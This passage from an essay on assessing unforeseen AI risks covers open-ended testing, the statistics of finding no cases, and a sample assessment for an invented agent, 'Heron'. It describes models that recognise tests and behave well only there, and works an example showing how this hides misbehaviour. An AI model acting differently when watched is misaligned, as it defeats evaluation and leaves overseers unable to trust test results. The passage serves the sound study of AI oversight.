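CFCs illustrate the limits of this method. A writer in 1960 could have imagined that a long-lasting gas would build up in the air and cause some damage, but she could hardly have described the effect on ozone. Her story would have been too vague to give an underwriter much basis for an estimate. The method is more promising when the knowledge exists but nobody has put it together. For example, researchers had already warned that AI agents might behave differently in groups, and a writer could have turned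 this warning into a story about a test whose agents were less isolated than its designers believed.

### Testing without a list

In open-ended testing, testers receive a model and instructions to look for anything worrying, instead of a fixed set of questions. They can follow up an odd answer, change their approach and try tools in unusual combinations. They may therefore find behaviour that nobody had described, which a multiple-choice test cannot reveal.

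Even when a test turns up a risk that is on no list, the testers still have to recognise it. Carpenter and colleagues point out that testers are limited by the prompts, hazards and test environments they can think of. Bengio and colleagues report that the results also depend on who the testers are, what instructions they get, how many attempts they make and which tools the model can use. For example, a team of programmers may notice a strange network connection but miss bad medical advice.

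Finding no cases of a behaviour in testing is weak evidence that it won't occur in use, even if every tester would recognise it. As with the food trial of 3,000 people, 3,000 conversations without a case suggest only that the behaviour occurs in less than about 0.1 per cent of conversations. If the public then has ten million conversations a day, a rate just below that would mean almost 10,000 cases a day.

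This estimate assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to tell the two apart. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, but recognises 95 per cent of the tests and behaves well in those. It then misbehaves in only 0.05 per cent of tests, and there is about a 22 per cent chance that 3,000 test conversations would show no misbehaviour (0.9995³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). If it had recognised none of the tests, the testers would almost certainly have seen about 30 cases.

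A test can therefore show that a model can do something, but not that it can't. Wisakanto and colleagues write that testers often can't tell whether they have found everything a model can do, and that their results tend to stay separate from other evidence. Stelling and colleagues found the same separation in the frameworks, where no company scored above 10 per cent for feeding its red teams' discoveries back into its analysis of how harm could occur. A tester could therefore find a new kind of risk without anyone adding it to the list.

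### An entry for an invented model

An assessor could combine these methods in half a page, as in the following entry for "Heron", an invented AI agent that can browse the web, run programs and edit its customers' files. All the figures are also invented.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| What we searched | Twenty-four testers held 2,000 open-ended sessions over two weeks. They included programmers, nurses, accountants and a fraud investigator. A separate team wrote 30 accident stories. We tested only in English and Spanish, and never ran more than ten copies of Heron together. |
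| What we found | The testers recorded 14 kinds of unexpected behaviour, six of them only once. We estimate that 0.3 per cent of further sessions like these would show a new kind. We have no estimate for other uses. |
| Conditions | Our findings hold only if the safety filter is on, copies of Heron cannot contact one another, and customers connect only the tools we tested. We check the first two every day. We cannot control which tools customers connect. |
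| Signs of greater ignorance | Heron is our first model that remembers earlier sessions, and nobody has observed it for longer than two weeks. We plan to reach five million users within a month. We can withdraw the model, but we cannot restore files that it has deleted. |
| What would change this assessment | We will reopen it within two days if a condition fails, if anyone reports a serious behaviour that is not among the 14, or if an outside team gets much better results with different tools. Otherwise we will review it after 90 days. |
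| Who disagrees | Two of our nine assessors would delay the release until we have tested 100 copies together. They doubt that we can keep copies apart. The other seven think that the daily check is enough. |

An outsider could check most of the statements in this entry, unlike a general warning about unexpected capabilities. She could ask for the records of the 2,000 sessions or find out whether anybody inspects the filter every day.

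The estimate of 0.3 per cent comes from the Good–Turing method, which divides the six kinds seen once by the 2,000 sessions. It covers only behaviour that these testers would notice in sessions like theirs. A reader could easily mistake it for the chance that Heron has a hidden danger, so the words "like these" should stay next to the number.

The conditions deal with indeterminacy. An official who reads them can see that the assessment doesn't cover customers who connect untested tools, and could require Heron to reject such tools. A daily check for contact between copies might have revealed that the isolation in OpenAI's test had failed.

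The search and the signs are ways to deal with ignorance, but they can't show how much of it there is. Heron's memory might cause no trouble, but the official can still use these lines to compare options. She might ask the company to start with 50,000 users instead of five million, or to keep copies of customers' files until people have used Heron for more than two weeks.

A company could fill in every line and still mislead her, for example by choosing inexperienced testers or calling every new behaviour a variant of an old one. She would need an independent reviewer with access to the test records. The line on disagreement also depends on people who can object without risking their jobs. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies, and seven got 0 per cent for involving internal auditors. At a company without such protections, an empty line might mean that everybody agreed or nobody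 dared to write anything.
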